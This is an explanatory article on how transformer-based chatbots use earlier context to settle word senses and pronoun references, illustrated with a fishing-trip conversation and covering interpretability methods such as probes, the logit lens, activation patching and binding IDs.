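# How a chatbot uses context to interpret a message, and how far its own account of this can be trusted

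## What a chatbot works with when it reads a message

A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Nearly every current chatbot uses a large language model, a neural network that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. The model interprets a message using the words of the message, the earlier text of the conversation, and the knowledge of language and the world held in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. Researchers use "context" to mean all the text the model has received before the point it is now processing. The knowledge held in the weights is training knowledge, which papers often call parametric knowledge. A user can ask a chatbot why it interpreted a message in a certain way, and it will usually give a fluent answer. But that answer may not match the computation that produced the interpretation, and checking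 whether it does requires some idea of what the computation was.

In a short invented conversation, a user writes, "Ana and Tom went fishing. Ana took the net and Tom took the bucket." The chatbot replies, "That sounds like a good day out." The user then writes, "She left it on the bank. What should I fetch?"

The sensible answer is the net, and most people would reach it without noticing any effort. But the last message names nobody and contains neither "net" nor "river". "Bank" must mean a riverside, and the main clue is the word "fishing" in the user's first message, combined with the knowledge that people who fish tend to stand beside water. "She" must be Ana, though the text never says that Ana is a woman, so the chatbot has to rely on what it learned about names in training. "It" must be the net because the pronoun is "she"; if it had been "he", "it" would have meant a bucket.

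### The chat becomes one sequence

Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for running language models, explains in its guide *Chat templates* that a chat model, like other models of its type, continues a sequence of tokens. The model does not receive the layout of the chat window, with its bubbles and speakers. A token is the unit in which the model reads and writes, and is either a word or a piece of a word. A common word such as "net" is typically one token, while a rare surname may take several.

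Software converts the conversation into such a sequence before passing it to the model. For the fishing chat, the sequence starts with a role marker, a special token (or a short run of them) which signals that the user is speaking. The tokens of the first message follow, then a marker that closes the turn. The chatbot's reply comes next, between its own markers, followed by the user's second message. Many formats end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face warns that without this marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying.

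Role markers are entries in the same vocabulary as ordinary words, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters that a model learns to parse during training. Formats vary. Hugging Face compares two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B. One wraps each user message in a pair of instruction markers and leaves the reply unlabeled, while the other labels every speaker. Either model would perform drastically worse if given the wrong markers. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that different model families use entirely different token sequences for the same role. The developers of PLaMo 2, a Japanese language model, gave it a dedicated separator token and used that token from the first stage of training. According to the *PLaMo 2 Technical Report* (2025), they expected this to reduce confusion when users' text contains formatting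 symbols.

Reading the conversation changes none of the weights. Training set them, and they stay as they are while people chat. So the fact that Ana took the net is nowhere in the model's long-term store; it exists only as tokens in the context and as the temporary numbers that the model computes from those tokens. When the user sends another message, the model again works from the whole sequence, now a little longer. (Products that seem to remember last week's chat usually manage it by pasting saved notes into the context.)

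### One layer, step by step

The token sequence goes through a transformer, the network design behind ChatGPT, Claude and most of their rivals. The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The vector for "bank" is the same at this point whether the text is about rivers or loans. A stack of layers then adds everything specific to the conversation. GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 96 layers.

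Much later work relies on the picture of this stack that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Each token position has one running vector, the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back in. If h is the vector as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step:

h′ = h + Attention(h)

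h″ = h′ + FeedForward(h′)

Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so the vector after the last layer is the original token vector plus every layer's contribution. A contribution stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do this. The vector has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so it can hold several kinds of information at once. For the word "it", the vector might encode that the word is a pronoun, that it is the object of "left", and, in later layers, that it refers to a net.

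The attention step moves information between positions, and no other part of the layer does. It consists of several attention heads that run in parallel, each copying information from earlier positions (or from the current one) to the current one. For every position, a head multiplies the vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what would be relevant at this position, the key encodes what a position has to offer, and the value is the content that travels if the two match. With qₜ for the query at the current position t, kₛ and vₛ for the key and value at position s, and d for the length of the query, the calculation is:

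score(t, s) = qₜ · kₛ / √d

weight(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / [exp(score(t, 1)) + … + exp(score(t, t))]

output(t) = weight(t, 1) v₁ + … + weight(t, t) vₜ

As a made-up example, suppose that one head, working at the position of "it", gives "net" a score of 2, "bucket" 1 and "fishing" 0, ignoring the other tokens. The exponentials of these scores are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A token that scores one point higher than another always gets about 2.7 times the weight. The head blends information from the three tokens in these proportions, and one more matrix converts the blend into an addition to the residual stream at "it".

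*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of such models, cautions against treating attention weights as a record of what mattered, because they correlate only weakly with causal importance. A weight measures how much of a value a head copied, but not what the value contained or whether any later layer used it.

One round of attention adds little context, because at the bottom of the stack each vector describes only its own token. Elhage and colleagues worked out what a second round adds in very small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward steps. When such a model reads the sequence A B C A B, the natural next token is C. A head in the first layer copies information about each token one place to the right, so the vector at C now includes information about the B before it. At the final B, a head in the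 second layer uses that information to attend to C and raises the probability of C as the next token. Elhage and colleagues call this second-layer head an induction head and found that it develops only in models with at least two attention layers. Similarly, in the fishing chat, the vector at "net" is far more useful for interpreting "it" once that vector includes some information about Ana.

After attention comes the feed-forward step, also known as the MLP:

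FeedForward(h) = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector to a much greater length, the function σ changes the result nonlinearly (in the original transformer it sets negative numbers to zero), and W₂ brings it back to the original size; b₁ and b₂ are learned constants. The same matrices apply at every position, and no information moves between positions during this step. Barez and colleagues describe a rough division of labour, in which attention mainly routes and combines information while feed-forward steps often transform it and retrieve facts that the model learned in training. On this account, attention carries information from "fishing" to "bank", and the association between fishing and riversides comes at least partly from the feed-forward steps.

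After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The same exponential formula as before converts the scores into probabilities. Software picks a token, appends it to the sequence, and runs the model again to get the next one.

### Why a late clue cannot reach back

The sum in the attention formula stops at t, the current position. In practice, a mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity, which gives it zero weight because the exponential of minus infinity is zero. *Causal Attention with Lookahead Keys* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2025) explains that, as a result, the query, key and value at each position encode only the text up to that position and stay fixed however the text continues. Software can therefore store and reuse the keys and values, which saves a great deal of computation.

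In the fishing chat, "fishing" comes well before "bank", so the layers can work out the riverside sense at the word "bank" itself. If the user had opened with "She left it on the bank" and mentioned the fishing trip only afterwards, no vector at "bank", in any layer, could contain information about the trip. The model might still answer correctly, because positions after "fishing" can draw on both words, but it would have to combine them at those later positions.

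Song and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "the old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. This is a garden-path sentence, meaning that its opening invites a wrong analysis. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) examines what happens to the wrong analysis. In "While Ana fished the river rose", the river first looks like the thing being fished, until "rose" rules that out. A comma after "fished" would have prevented the mistake. The experimenters placed garden-path sentences before fragments of new text. One measure was how strongly a model then preferred to treat a noun in the fragment as an object. The abandoned analysis continued to influence the text that followed. This fits the constraint that early vectors stay in place, where later positions can keep drawing on them. The models also adapted towards the correct structure, and swapping internal states between runs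 showed that the influences of the wrong and correct analyses on later text come from different positions in the sentence.

If being unable to use later words when processing earlier ones hurts a model's performance in ordinary use, then showing it the same message twice should help, since every word in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested this on seven commercial models. Without step-by-step reasoning, repetition gave a statistically significant improvement in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test and a significant loss in none, though the threshold (p < 0.1) was lenient. The most striking gain came on a task they had designed to demonstrate the method's benefit, naming the 25th of 50 names, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite went from 21.33% to 97.33%. Two other results suggest that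 word order is the cause. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length did not help, and in multiple-choice tests the gain was larger when the answer options came before the question, so that without repetition the model had to process the options before seeing the question.

Those models date from early 2025. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating only the least predictable tokens gives most of the same benefit on several open model families, the newest being Gemma 4. When Leviathan and colleagues let their models reason in writing before answering, the advantage of repetition nearly vanished (5 wins, 1 loss, 22 ties). Their explanation is that reasoning often starts by restating the request, which in effect gives the model a second copy.

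The constraint is also a design choice. Song and colleagues built a variant that keeps updating the keys of earlier tokens as more text arrives, and it predicted text better than the standard design at every size they tried. In the standard left-to-right model, though, the effect of a late clue appears after the clue.

### What counts as a reading

A reading is the interpretation a model gives a message, as measured by its effects on the model's internal states and reply. A model has read "it" as the net if its reply sends the user to fetch the net, and if the internal states behind that reply differ in the right way from those it would have had if Ana had taken the bucket. It remains an open question whether a model that passes every such test understands the message in a fuller sense, as a person on the riverbank would, but the tests work the same way whatever the answer.

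The reply alone is weak evidence of how the model interpreted the message. "Fetch the net" doesn't show which meaning of "bank" the model used, since the answer would be the same if Ana had left the net on the steps of a financial institution. It also doesn't show that the model linked "she" to Ana. A model might answer "net" only because nets go with fishing more than buckets do, and be right by luck. Researchers can expose some of these shortcuts by changing or deleting words in the input and observing the reply, a method known as input ablation. To find out what happened between the input and the reply, they need tools that work directly on the vectors.

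### Probes, the logit lens and activation patching

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to pick out one piece of information from a model's internal vectors. To probe for the sense of "bank", they would collect many sentences containing the word, label each one "river" or "money", run them through the model, and record the vector at "bank" in a chosen layer. A linear probe then learns one weight for each number in the vector, so that the weighted sum is high for "river" sentences and low for "money" sentences. If the probe also classifies new sentences correctly, the information is present in that layer and simple to extract. Repeating this for each layer shows where the information first appears.

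Probes can overstate what a model represents, because a flexible enough classifier may work out the answer itself from stray cues, or even memorise noise. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, in which researchers assign the labels at random and train a second probe on them. The difference between the two probes' accuracies, which they call selectivity, shows how much of the success comes from the model's vectors and how much from the probe's own capacity. Low accuracy does not prove that the information is absent, since the vectors may hold it in a form that a simple probe cannot extract.

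The logit lens needs no training. It takes the vector from a middle layer and applies the matrix that normally follows the last layer, as if the computation had stopped early. This gives a ranking of possible next tokens at each depth. In the A B C A B sequence, for example, C might enter the top twenty halfway through a twelve-layer model and rank first by the end. In the fishing chat, a researcher could apply the lens partway through the reply, just after "Fetch the", and see at which layer "net" starts to rank above "bucket". At the word "it" in the user's message, the lens would mostly show guesses about the next word, "on", rather than what "it" refers to.

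Middle layers may not store information in the format that the final matrix decodes, so a muddled ranking from the logit lens may reflect a poor translation. The tuned lens refines the method with a learned correction for each layer, but it sometimes skips the intermediate steps that a researcher wanted to see. A newer related method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a state tends to promote in later output. The logit lens also does not test whether the rest of the computation depended on the word it recovers from a vector.

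Activation patching does test that. Researchers run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes to match. For the fishing chat, the second input would say that Ana took the bucket and Tom took the net. The researchers could measure the output as the logit of "net" minus the logit of "bucket" just after "Fetch the". This difference might be +3 in the original run and −3 in the swapped one (again, invented numbers). They would then rerun the original input but, at one layer, replace the vector at "it" with the vector from the swapped run. The text would still say that Ana took the net. If the difference nevertheless fell to −1.5, this one replacement would have produced 4.5 of the 6 points that separate the two runs, or 75%. The vector at "it" would then evidently carry information about the object,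 and the answer would depend on that information.

A failed patch is harder to interpret. The model may hold the same information at several positions, or have another way to reach the same answer, so replacing one state changes nothing. A successful patch shows that a state matters but not what it contains. The state may hold the answer itself or only an intermediate signal that later layers need to find it.

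Probing and patching can give conflicting results for the same vector. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in models that count objects in images. In the last layer, probes could read the count accurately from the objects' vectors, but patching those vectors no longer affected the model's answer. In the middle layers, patching flipped the answer even though probes could barely detect the count. Those were vision models, but *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar gap using a different kind of test. It broke a model's internal states into many small components, called features, and sorted them by whether a probe relied on them, the model's output was sensitive to them, or both. Removing features in the last group flipped the output far more often than removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

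Part of the reason a model carries information it does not use is that its residual stream is additive. What one layer writes stays in the vector by default, so a detail used in an early layer can still be present in the last one, even if no layer in between has used it again. The model also computes most of its vectors before it processes the user's question, so the vector at the word "bank" cannot depend on whether the user will ask what to fetch or where to look. A probe may well find the riverside sense there with near-perfect accuracy, even though the reply "Fetch the net" would have been the same without it.

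## How earlier words settle the sense of an ambiguous word

Training produces a single starting vector for every use of "bank", so that vector combines the riverside and financial senses. It is probably closer to the financial sense, because people write about money more often than rivers. In the fishing chat, the layers must shift the vector towards the riverside sense, using information that attention copies from "fishing" and "net".

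The shift can build up over several layers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a linear probe gives negative scores for the money sense and positive scores for the river sense, and that the starting vector scores −1. If one head's output adds 2 and another's adds 0.5, the vector will score +1.5 in a later layer. By the last layer, the vector should also favour continuations about rivers over ones about loans. Researchers have checked parts of this account, mostly in models much smaller than a current chatbot.

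### Attention heads that find the clue

In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) looked for the attention heads that use earlier words to settle an ambiguous word's sense in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. They used pairs of sentences such as "She liked the marinated lamb" and "She liked the friendly lamb", in which the clue comes before the ambiguous noun. They left out the verbs in their dataset because the clue came after the verb, as in "broke the promise", and a left-to-right model cannot use later words when it processes the verb.

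For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for "lamb" and tested how well such distances predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings were. The distances explained 15% of the variation in the ratings for the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters, 52% for a model with 410 million, and about 60% for the best model, which had 6.9 billion. The human benchmark was 64%.

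The smallest model nearly reached its final score by step 2,000, 1.4% of the way through training, with marked jumps around steps 1,000 and 2,000. The larger models kept improving for longer. During the smallest model's first 2,000 steps, two heads in its third layer began to attend strongly from the noun to the clue. By the end of training, one of them gave the clue 0.76 of its attention on average.

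That head might just be attending to the previous word, whatever it is. To test this, Rivière and Trott inserted filler words, as in "friendly sort of lamb". The head now attended mainly to "of", while another head in the same layer still attended to "friendly". When the clue was a verb, as in "He polished the case", a largely different set of heads attended to it. The 410-million-parameter model had more flexible heads. A few attended to the clue whatever its part of speech, and some also did so despite the filler words.

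Attention weights are poor evidence of cause, so Rivière and Trott also disabled heads by setting the matrices that compute queries and keys to zero. In the smallest model, the share of the original score lost was about 21 percentage points larger when they disabled the two candidate heads than when they disabled other heads in the same layer. In the larger model the extra loss was tiny, and there was none in the layer that tracked human ratings best. They suggest that several heads there do overlapping work. So it would be surprising if a single head settled the sense of "bank" in a far larger chatbot. It is also unclear whether these heads deal specifically with ambiguity or would do the same for an unambiguous phrase like "marinated pork". In the fishing chat, "fishing" is a whole turn away from "bank", a much longer distance than the one tested with "sort of".

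Ordinary training text does not label word senses. To test whether models separate senses without such labels, Regneri, Scheller and Laue invented ambiguous words in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026). They replaced both "structure" and "marmalade" in a collection of recipes with "structalade", made many similar substitutions, and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on the altered text. The models' internal vectors distinguished the two meanings by context. But when an invented word merged two similar things, such as "papango" for mango and papaya, the vectors stayed general. A model may therefore separate two uses of a word only if they appear in different enough contexts.

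### Measuring the distance between two uses

The usual measure of how differently a model represents two uses of a word is the cosine distance between their vectors a and b:

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine distance is 0 if two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Marques, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation*, describe a way to apply it to natural text. They choose a word whose meaning varies by subject, such as "current" in physics, economics and geography, and collect its occurrences from Wikipedia. All the occurrences start from the same vector, apart from any encoding of position, so if the vectors for two subjects form separate groups in a later layer, context must have separated them.

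The separation score for each occurrence of the word depends on its average distance to its own group, w, and its average distance to the other group, o. The score is (o − w) divided by the larger of o and w. It is near 1 when the groups are well separated and near 0 when they overlap. The method's weakness is that it uses an article's subject as a proxy for the word's sense. "Water" might also form separate groups in physics and geography articles, even though it means the same thing in both.

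Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, followed ambiguous words through every layer of three left-to-right models. Their material covered homonyms, such as "bank", and words with newer, related senses, such as "mouse". After checks, they had 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 of the other kind for each model. Besides the distance between the vectors at the ambiguous word, they used the logit lens to compare the next-token predictions at each layer. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

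KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities of token i in the two contexts. Identical predictions have a divergence of 0. If "of" had a probability of 90% and "account" 10% in one context, and the reverse in the other, the divergence would be about 1.76.

In a second experiment, they used activation patching, copying the vector at the ambiguous word from one sentence into the other. They then counted how many of the ten likeliest next tokens matched those of the sentence that supplied the vector. The results for homonyms were as follows (the distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models):

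| Model | Distance: early, middle, late layers | Matching predictions after a patch: early, middle, late layers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-Small (117 million parameters) | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 34%, 77–79%, 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 28–34%, 73–78%, 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 23–24%, 66–69%, 95% |

In all three models, the vectors for the two uses move apart and then partly back together, while the predictions keep diverging up to the last layers. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence between the predictions rose from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 in the middle layers and 16.45 in the late layers. Scott and colleagues conclude that the late vectors still carry the difference in sense, in a form that cosine distance largely misses.

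### What the distances and patches support

In a left-to-right model, this kind of evidence requires a clue before the ambiguous word. The paper's main text illustrates the patching with "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". These sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so their vectors at "bank" are identical in every layer, and swapping them would change nothing. However, the published list of patching sentences does not include this pair. It has "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", and most of its other pairs also have a clue before the ambiguous word.

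The list for the distance measurements has more serious problems. It includes "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", where the distance at "pen" must be exactly zero because the sentences are identical up to that word. Yet Scott and colleagues report that this pair passed their check for different next-token predictions in all three models. The pair could not have passed at "pen", so either the check used a later position or the list is wrong.

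Other pairs differ in much more than sense. In "The bank of the river was muddy", only "The" comes before "bank", and "river" comes after it. In "I need to go to the bank to deposit money", six words come before "bank". Some of the distance between the two vectors must therefore reflect the different openings and positions. As a control, Scott and colleagues measured words in reordered sentences, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", but only in Llama. The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, against 0.55 for the homonyms, so word order alone does not explain the result. A better control would compare the same word, in the same sense, in two unrelated sentences. Rivière and Trott's dataset has same-sense pairs for every word, but its sentences are closely matched. Without a comparison across unrelated sentences, we can't tell how much of Qwen's distance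 of 0.63 is due to sense.

The late patching result of about 95% is weaker evidence than it seems. Scott and colleagues state that they inserted the vector at the ambiguous word, but not where they read the resulting predictions. If they read them at the same word, a late patch replaces almost everything those predictions depend on. After the last layer, only the final matrix remains, so the match would be perfect whatever the vector contained. Patching and reading at the last position would guarantee a near-perfect match for the same reason. If they patched the ambiguous word but read the predictions at the end of the sentence, the vector could affect them only through attention in the remaining layers, so the effect should fade as the patch moves to later layers. It grows instead, which suggests that they read the predictions at the patched word. The result therefore gives little evidence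 that later words draw on the sense stored at "bank", whereas a strong late effect at the end of the sentence would have supported that claim.

The middle layers are more informative. After a patch there, the remaining layers can still attend to earlier words in the receiving sentence, such as "local". Even so, about two-thirds to four-fifths of the top predictions matched those of the other sentence. Pairs qualified only if their unpatched sentences shared fewer than 40% of top predictions. By that depth, the vector at the word already holds much of the context needed for the next prediction. It is less clear whether this context is specifically the word's sense, because many pairs also switch grammatical category, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards", and nouns and verbs take different continuations whatever they mean.

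Because the distances become smaller again in late layers, a researcher who measured word senses only in the last layers might conclude that a model barely distinguished a riverbank from a lender, even when its predictions differed sharply. The best layer to measure also varies between models. Marques and colleagues, whose toolkit reports every layer, cite a 2024 study by Liu and others in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of Llama-2's 32.

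### When the clue arrives late

Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, tracked how a late clue changes the vectors of earlier words. They gave RoBERTa, an older language model, a sentence one word at a time, reran the model after each addition, and recorded how far a chosen token's vector moved. In garden-path sentences such as "While Ana fished the river rose", the movements were disrupted around the word that exposes the misreading, then recovered. A classifier could use the sequence of movements to tell these sentences from unambiguous controls almost perfectly, but it failed when the researchers shuffled the sequence. The signal was present even in the vector of the sentence's first word.

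RoBERTa reads in both directions, so "rose" can change the model's vector for "While". The study shows that a late clue can reorganise such a model's representation of a whole sentence. A chatbot reads left to right, so it would have to make any such change at "rose" or later.

*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2024) is closer to the chatbot's case because it examined garden-path sentences in left-to-right models. Most of the features active in the models' internal states matched one interpretation of the sentence, but some matched the other, so the models seemed to give weight to both at once. The models did not reuse those features when answering follow-up questions, so a chatbot's answer to a question about an ambiguous sentence may come from a different computation than the one that predicted the sentence's next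 word.

### Where disambiguation still fails

On the standard test, current models rarely choose the wrong sense. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) compared 57 models on choosing a word's sense from those listed in WordNet, a large dictionary-like database. The leading models scored about 95%, and the best reached 95.6%. Philippov and colleagues treat this as a ceiling because the test supplies the possible senses, whereas a chatbot gets no list of meanings when a user writes "bank".

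Many of the remaining errors involve distinctions that people also struggle with. For example, WordNet separates a bank as an institution from a bank as a building, but "I'll meet you at the bank" fits both. When three lexicographers reviewed the hardest items, their agreement was only 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Merging similar senses improved both their agreement and the models' accuracy. A leading model performed within the range of agreement between experts on merged senses, but significantly below it on WordNet's fine distinctions.

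Rare senses are a more worrying weakness. Marques and colleagues report that Navigli's 2026 overview of the field describes persistent failures on them. *Inspicio* (2026), which deals with historical languages, reaches a similar judgement from earlier studies and adds that models also struggle with senses that depend on subtle context. Much of the evidence for these judgements comes from models of GPT-4o's generation. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which GPT-4o scored 82.5 on a sample of 400 items, while a human expert scored 91.25.

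Newer models have probably narrowed the gap, but an average score can hide it. If rare senses made up 5% of a test and a model got 40% of them wrong, its overall score would drop by only two points. One rare sense of "last" is the foot-shaped block on which a cobbler makes a shoe. If a message said that Ana was a cobbler and had left a boot "on the last", the word "cobbler" would have to outweigh a starting vector for "last" that training had based almost entirely on the senses "final" and "previous".

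## How a word is linked to people and things mentioned earlier

Even after a chatbot has interpreted "bank" as a riverbank, it can't identify what to fetch until it connects "she" and "it" to a person and an object from the user's first message, because those two words carry almost no information by themselves.

### Repeated words

The simplest link is between two occurrences of the same word, and the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues found can make it. If a chat mentions "Ana Silva" and later returns to "Ana", an induction head attends to "Silva" and makes it more likely to be the next word. This follows the pattern A B … A → B, where A is "Ana" and B is "Silva". *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) takes its definition of induction heads from a 2022 study by Olsson and others.

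An induction head needs a repeated word, and "She left it on the bank" repeats neither "Ana" nor "net". Even repetition may not be enough. If the user had begun a sentence with "Ana took the", a head that matched only "the" would support "net" and "bucket" equally. To answer the user's question, the model needs a link from "she" to Ana and another from Ana to the net. Most research has studied the second link, from person to object, usually with the person's name repeated in the question.

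### Matching labels for Ana and the net

Researchers call the link between a person or thing and its attributes "binding". In the fishing trip example, the model has to get this link from the context. Its vectors must represent who is carrying what, not just that the message mentions Ana, Tom, a net and a bucket, because the same four words would appear if Ana and Tom had swapped loads.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that a model adds matching labels, which they call binding IDs, to the vectors of things that belong together. For the fishing chat, their account would be:

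vector at "Ana" = f(Ana) + p₁  vector at "net" = g(net) + q₁

vector at "Tom" = f(Tom) + p₂  vector at "bucket" = g(bucket) + q₂

The terms f and g represent the content of each word. The vectors p₁ and q₁ label Ana and the net as members of the first pair, and p₂ and q₂ label the members of the second pair. The model identifies what Ana took by finding the object whose label matches hers.

Feng and Steinhardt tested this on a version of LLaMA with 30 billion parameters. One context stated that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and the question was which city one of them lives in. To isolate the labels, they averaged the vectors at the second country over many such contexts and subtracted the average at the first. The countries cancel out, leaving roughly q₂ − q₁. They then added this difference to the first country's vector and subtracted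 it from the second's, which should swap the two labels while leaving "France" and "Thailand" where they were. They did the same for the people.

| Labels swapped | Correct about the first person | Correct about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| The countries' | 0% | 3% |
| The people's | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

An answer counts as correct here if it agrees with the text, after a correction for the model's general preference for some answers over others. If the swap had only confused the model, it should still have picked the right country of the two about half the time. Accuracy near zero means the model consistently linked each person to the other person's country. Swapping both sets of labels restored the original pairs, and adding random vectors instead had almost no effect. Swapping the labels of "net" and "bucket" in the same way should make a chatbot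 send the user to fetch the bucket, even though the text still says that Ana took the net.

Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model of the LLaMA and Pythia families, and binding IDs taken from one task worked in others. They also found that the models used a different mechanism for one question-answering task.

In another experiment, researchers changed the position information attached to the vectors, so that the two people or the two countries appeared to trade places. The answers barely changed. Order could still matter, because the vectors already contained their labels when the researchers made the change. A label could mean something like "first pair", and later work suggests that it often does.

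### Looking back for the answer

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* showed that matching labels exist, but explained less about how a model uses them to answer a question. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced that process by giving models stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then asking what a character believes a container holds. Most of their published analysis is of Llama-3-70B-Instruct, but they also tested a larger Llama model and a Qwen model.

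The researchers call this process a lookback. The model makes two copies of one piece of information. It puts one copy, the address, beside the payload, which is information that may be useful later. It puts the other copy, the pointer, where the model needs an answer. In the attention formula, the pointer supplies the query, the address supplies the key, and the payload supplies the value.

On this account, the model answers the question "What did Ana take?" with two lookbacks. While processing the first message, it labels Ana as the first person and the net as the first object, and puts both labels at the word "net". When it processes the question, it puts another copy of "first person" at the position where the answer will begin. In the first lookback, the model matches this copy to the one at "net" and retrieves the label "first object". In the second, it uses that label as a pointer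 to retrieve the word "net" itself.

There is good evidence for the intermediate step. In one experiment, Prakash and colleagues gave the model a story for which the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned. A second story had the characters and containers in the opposite order and different drinks, and its correct answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the vector at the final position from the second story's run into the original run. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", so by then the vector contained the retrieved word. When they copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", the first drink in the original story.

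"Beer" was the first drink in the original story, but it was not the answer to either story. The copied vector must therefore have carried something close to "the first drink", which the model then looked up in the text it had. The effect held in all 80 pairs tested, though these included only stories that the model already answered correctly.

An induction head also relies on information that an earlier head has moved, but the earlier head moves it only to the next token. In a lookback, the model copies the same label to both the place that stores the answer and the place that will need it. Prakash and colleagues suggest that this suits a model that processes text before the question arrives, because it can store the information about the net with an address and retrieve it only if a question requires it.

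### Why order fails in a long list

The order labels "first" and "second" are easy to keep apart when there are only two people. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to twenty groups, such as a series of people who each take an object, and found that order labels became unreliable in the middle of the list. The models compensated with two other mechanisms. For the question "What did Ana take?", the three mechanisms would work as follows.

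The positional mechanism uses the order of the groups. Ana is in the first group, so the model retrieves the object in the first group, the net.

The lexical mechanism uses the name in the question. The model looks for the object bound to "Ana", wherever it is in the list, and again finds the net.

The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself. If the answer is "net", a signal that originated at "net" leads the model back to that word. This solves a problem with questions such as "Who took the net?". The answer, "Ana", comes before "net", so the vector at "Ana" can't contain any information about the net, and the model can't find her by searching for a person bound to it. But when the model processes "net", it can store a pointer to "Ana" there. The word "net" in the question later retrieves that pointer, which leads to "Ana".

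In ordinary text all three mechanisms give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts on which the mechanisms would disagree. In the original text of a version of their example with fishing gear, Ana took the net, Tom the bucket, Eva the rod and Leo the bait, and the question is what Leo took. In the second text, Tom took the net, Ana the rod, Eva the bucket and Leo the bait, and the question is what Ana took. The researchers run the model on the second text, copy the vector at the final position just before the model retrieves its answer, and insert it into the run on the original text.

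| Mechanism | What the copied vector would carry | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second group | Bucket |
| Lexical | Ana | Net |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "rod" | Rod |

If the insertion had no effect, the answer would remain "bait". But "rod" is also the answer to the second text, so the copied vector might contain the answer itself instead of a pointer. To check this, the researchers changed the second text so that its answer appeared nowhere in the original. The model then stopped giving the second text's answer, as expected if it had received a pointer with nothing to point to. When they copied the vector one layer later, after the model had retrieved the word, it did give that answer.

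With twenty groups, the positional mechanism determined the output almost alone at the start and end of the list, but in only about 20% of cases in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right one, as if the model had only an approximate position. When another mechanism took over, the lexical one was stronger if the answer came last in its group, as "net" does in "Ana took the net", and the reflexive one was stronger if it came first.

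Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the mechanisms in a formula that predicts a score for each group i in the list:

score(i) = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex(i_L) · 1{i = i_L} + w_ref(i_R) · 1{i = i_R}

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals indicate, and the w terms are weights learned from data. The expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive signals each favour exactly one group. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ is greater in the middle of the list, so the positional signal there spreads over neighbouring groups.

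They compared the formula's predictions with the model's actual probabilities using Jensen–Shannon similarity. If P and Q are the two distributions and M is their average, the similarity is 1 − ½[KL(P‖M) + KL(Q‖M)], with logarithms to base 2. Identical distributions score 1. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B on sentences about musicians, where each group consists of a person, a style and an instrument.

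| Version of the formula | Answer first in its group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without positional | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without lexical | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without reflexive | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
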